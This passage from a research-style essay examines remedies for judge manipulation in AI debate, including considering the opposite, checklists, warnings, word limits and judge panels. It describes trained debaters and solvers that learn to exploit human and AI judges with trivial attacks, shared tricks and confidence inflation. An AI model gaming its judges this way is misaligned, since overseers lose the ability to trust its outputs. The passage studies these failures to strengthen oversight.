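| Panels of judges | Random errors and differences between individuals | Yes |

A remedy works against a trained debater only if it weakens the best message the debater can find. In the example with 16 messages, a rule that cut the tactic's average effect from 0.1 to zero would barely help, because the debater would still win over an even judge 63% of the time. A rule that halved the effect's standard deviation but left the average unchanged would reduce this to 59%.

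**Considering the opposite.** Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) returned to the experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two conflicting studies. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Telling students to be objective made little difference. Asking the question largely removed the bias in how students rated the evidence, and their attitudes no longer became more extreme.

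A debate judge could similarly ask whether a reply would seem as good if the other debater had made it. This should help most when the judge has a strong opinion or has already accepted the first speaker's account, and less when the judge has no preference. It also gives little protection against messages that mislead people whatever they believe, which a trained debater would look for.

A debate already shows the judge the opposite case, so the instruction may add less than it did for the students. Still, seeing an alternative doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Kenton and colleagues showed their AI judge two solutions side by side, hoping that a correct one would help it spot an incorrect one, but the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than before.

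**Checklists and structured criteria.** Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2007) gave trial judges in Florida three short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. On average, the judges solved slightly more than one. The researchers concluded that judges often rely on intuition, and recommended checklists, among other measures, to make them stop and think. The study did not test whether checklists improved decisions.

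The debate experiments suggest that a judge could use a checklist to note which claims are backed by a verified quotation, which attacks went unanswered, and whether each reply answered the objection or changed the meaning of the original claim. The judge could also check the decisive claim before reading the other side's response to it, since the AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments benefited from a critic only when they tested its claims themselves.

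Debaters can learn to exploit a fixed list. If judges count unanswered attacks, a debater will make many trivial ones, and its opponent will have to use its words to answer them. Kenton and colleagues also tried to make the judge's task more orderly by requiring the solver to write in short, numbered steps. The solver became less accurate than with free-form solutions and eventually exploited the judge more severely. They suspect that the formatting distracted the solver from the mathematics. A checklist for the judge would not distract the solver in this way, but the result is a reason to test such rules before relying on them.

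The evidence on warning judges about debaters' tactics is discouraging. Warned people still use false information, and the judges at Brown who noticed a rhetorical style were no more accurate than the others. A general warning may just make judges sceptical of both debaters.

Training makes this worse, because a debater can switch to tactics that the warning doesn't mention. Suppose a warning makes 8 of the 16 messages in the example useless. The debater picks the best of the other eight and still wins over an even judge 63% of the time, down from 65%. An opponent who points out a trick as it happens, like the opposing lawyers in the stealing-thunder experiments, can be more specific than any advance warning. The judge would still have to check the accusation, though.

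**Word limits** have the best evidence of any of these rules, though it comes from training experiments that used only an AI judge. The limit applied to critiques and replies but not to the original solution, and a debater that exceeded it lost some of its reward. The limit did not remove other kinds of persuasion. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language than at lower limits and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy held up.

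People may need a word limit for a different reason, which is to keep their attention. Carro and colleagues allowed their judges' debaters 100 words per turn for this purpose, but did not compare this with longer speeches. The Brown debates can't show whether a limit helps either, because their longer speeches also contained an extra reason.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a tight length limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. This could matter even more with human judges, because jurors often failed to recognise a flaw in a study until someone showed them why it mattered. A limit may also favour false attacks. A debater needs about ten words to claim that its opponent has taken a quotation out of context, but the opponent may need fifty to show that it hasn't. An experiment could compare limits of 50, 150 and 500 words on the same questions to find which one makes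 human judges most accurate.

### Panels of human judges

Carro and colleagues tested panels by reanalysing the verdicts of people who had each read a debate alone. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, then worked out how each group would have voted.

| Method | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

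Both increases were statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but they compare the same groups before and after a debate, so they don't show how much better a panel is than a single judge. Voting also exaggerates the change, because it makes a group more accurate than its members when most of them tend to be right and less accurate when most tend to be wrong. Of the 216 people in these groups, 43 switched to the true answer and 15 to the false one, a net gain of 13 percentage points, compared with 19 for the groups.

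The individual verdicts give a better estimate of the benefit of voting. In the three experiments that supplied the judges, about 59% of people were right after the debate. If three such people make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues found. Voting therefore seems to add about four percentage points.

The case for weighting votes by confidence is weaker. Weighted votes gave the right answer in 47 groups, while a simple majority did so in 45. Weighting also depends on confident judges being more accurate, which they were in these debates but not in the detective stories at Brown. Once developers reward debaters on weighted votes, a debater can also gain by making the judges who already favor it more certain.

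Discussion after the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. In another part of the study, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict and then discussed the question in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Among people who started with a false general belief about the topic, accuracy stayed at 48% while average confidence rose from about 63 to 68 out of 100. When people instead discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

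Discussion did help Salerno and colleagues' mock jurors, but those jurors had heard a specific account of a study's flaws and perhaps had more to explain to one another. The online discussions were also short.

### Why voting cannot remove a shared error

Voting cancels random mistakes, but not a mistake that most judges make together. Judges could be right 60% of the time on average in two different ways. Every question could be equally hard, with judges erring independently. Or the false side could have found a trick that works on a third of the questions, so that only 30% of judges are right on those and 75% are right on the rest.

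| Judges voting | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with the trick | Accuracy on the questions where the trick works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% | 22% |
| 7 | 71% | 66% | 13% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% | Nearly 0% |

With the trick, accuracy never rises above two-thirds, and on the affected questions a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. A larger panel's verdicts also contain less random noise, so a debater in training can learn more quickly which tricks fool the majority.

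A shared belief can limit a panel, as it did in the human groups studied by Carro and colleagues. In half of the groups, most members had started with the true general belief about the topic, and in the other half, most had started with the false one. The debate helped both kinds of group. But when the researchers weighted the votes after the debate by confidence, 86% of the groups in the first half were right, compared with only 44% in the second, which is worse than a coin toss.

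AI panels can share errors even more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared automated judges that score text against written criteria. On 83 questions that one judge had confidently got wrong, the researchers took the median verdict of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The median matched that judge's wrong answer 82 times. The models' mistakes were not independent, even though the models came from different companies and were given criteria.

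Variety may still help when judges discuss a debate. Carro and colleagues found that when panels of seven copies of the same AI model discussed a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. In panels that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels were also told to adopt different demographic identities, so either difference could explain the improvement. Forcing three copies of one model to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Nobody appears to have compared panels of people chosen for their different beliefs with panels chosen for their similar ones.

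Panels also take more human time. With 300 verdicts, developers could label 300 debates with one judge each at about 59% accuracy, or 100 debates with three judges each at about 63%, and the larger set might well be better for training. UK AISI's research agenda raises the same problem about giving judges more time to reflect, since slower judges produce less training data. Developers could save panels for debates where a single judge is unsure, but a debater that has learned to make judges confident would escape the extra scrutiny.
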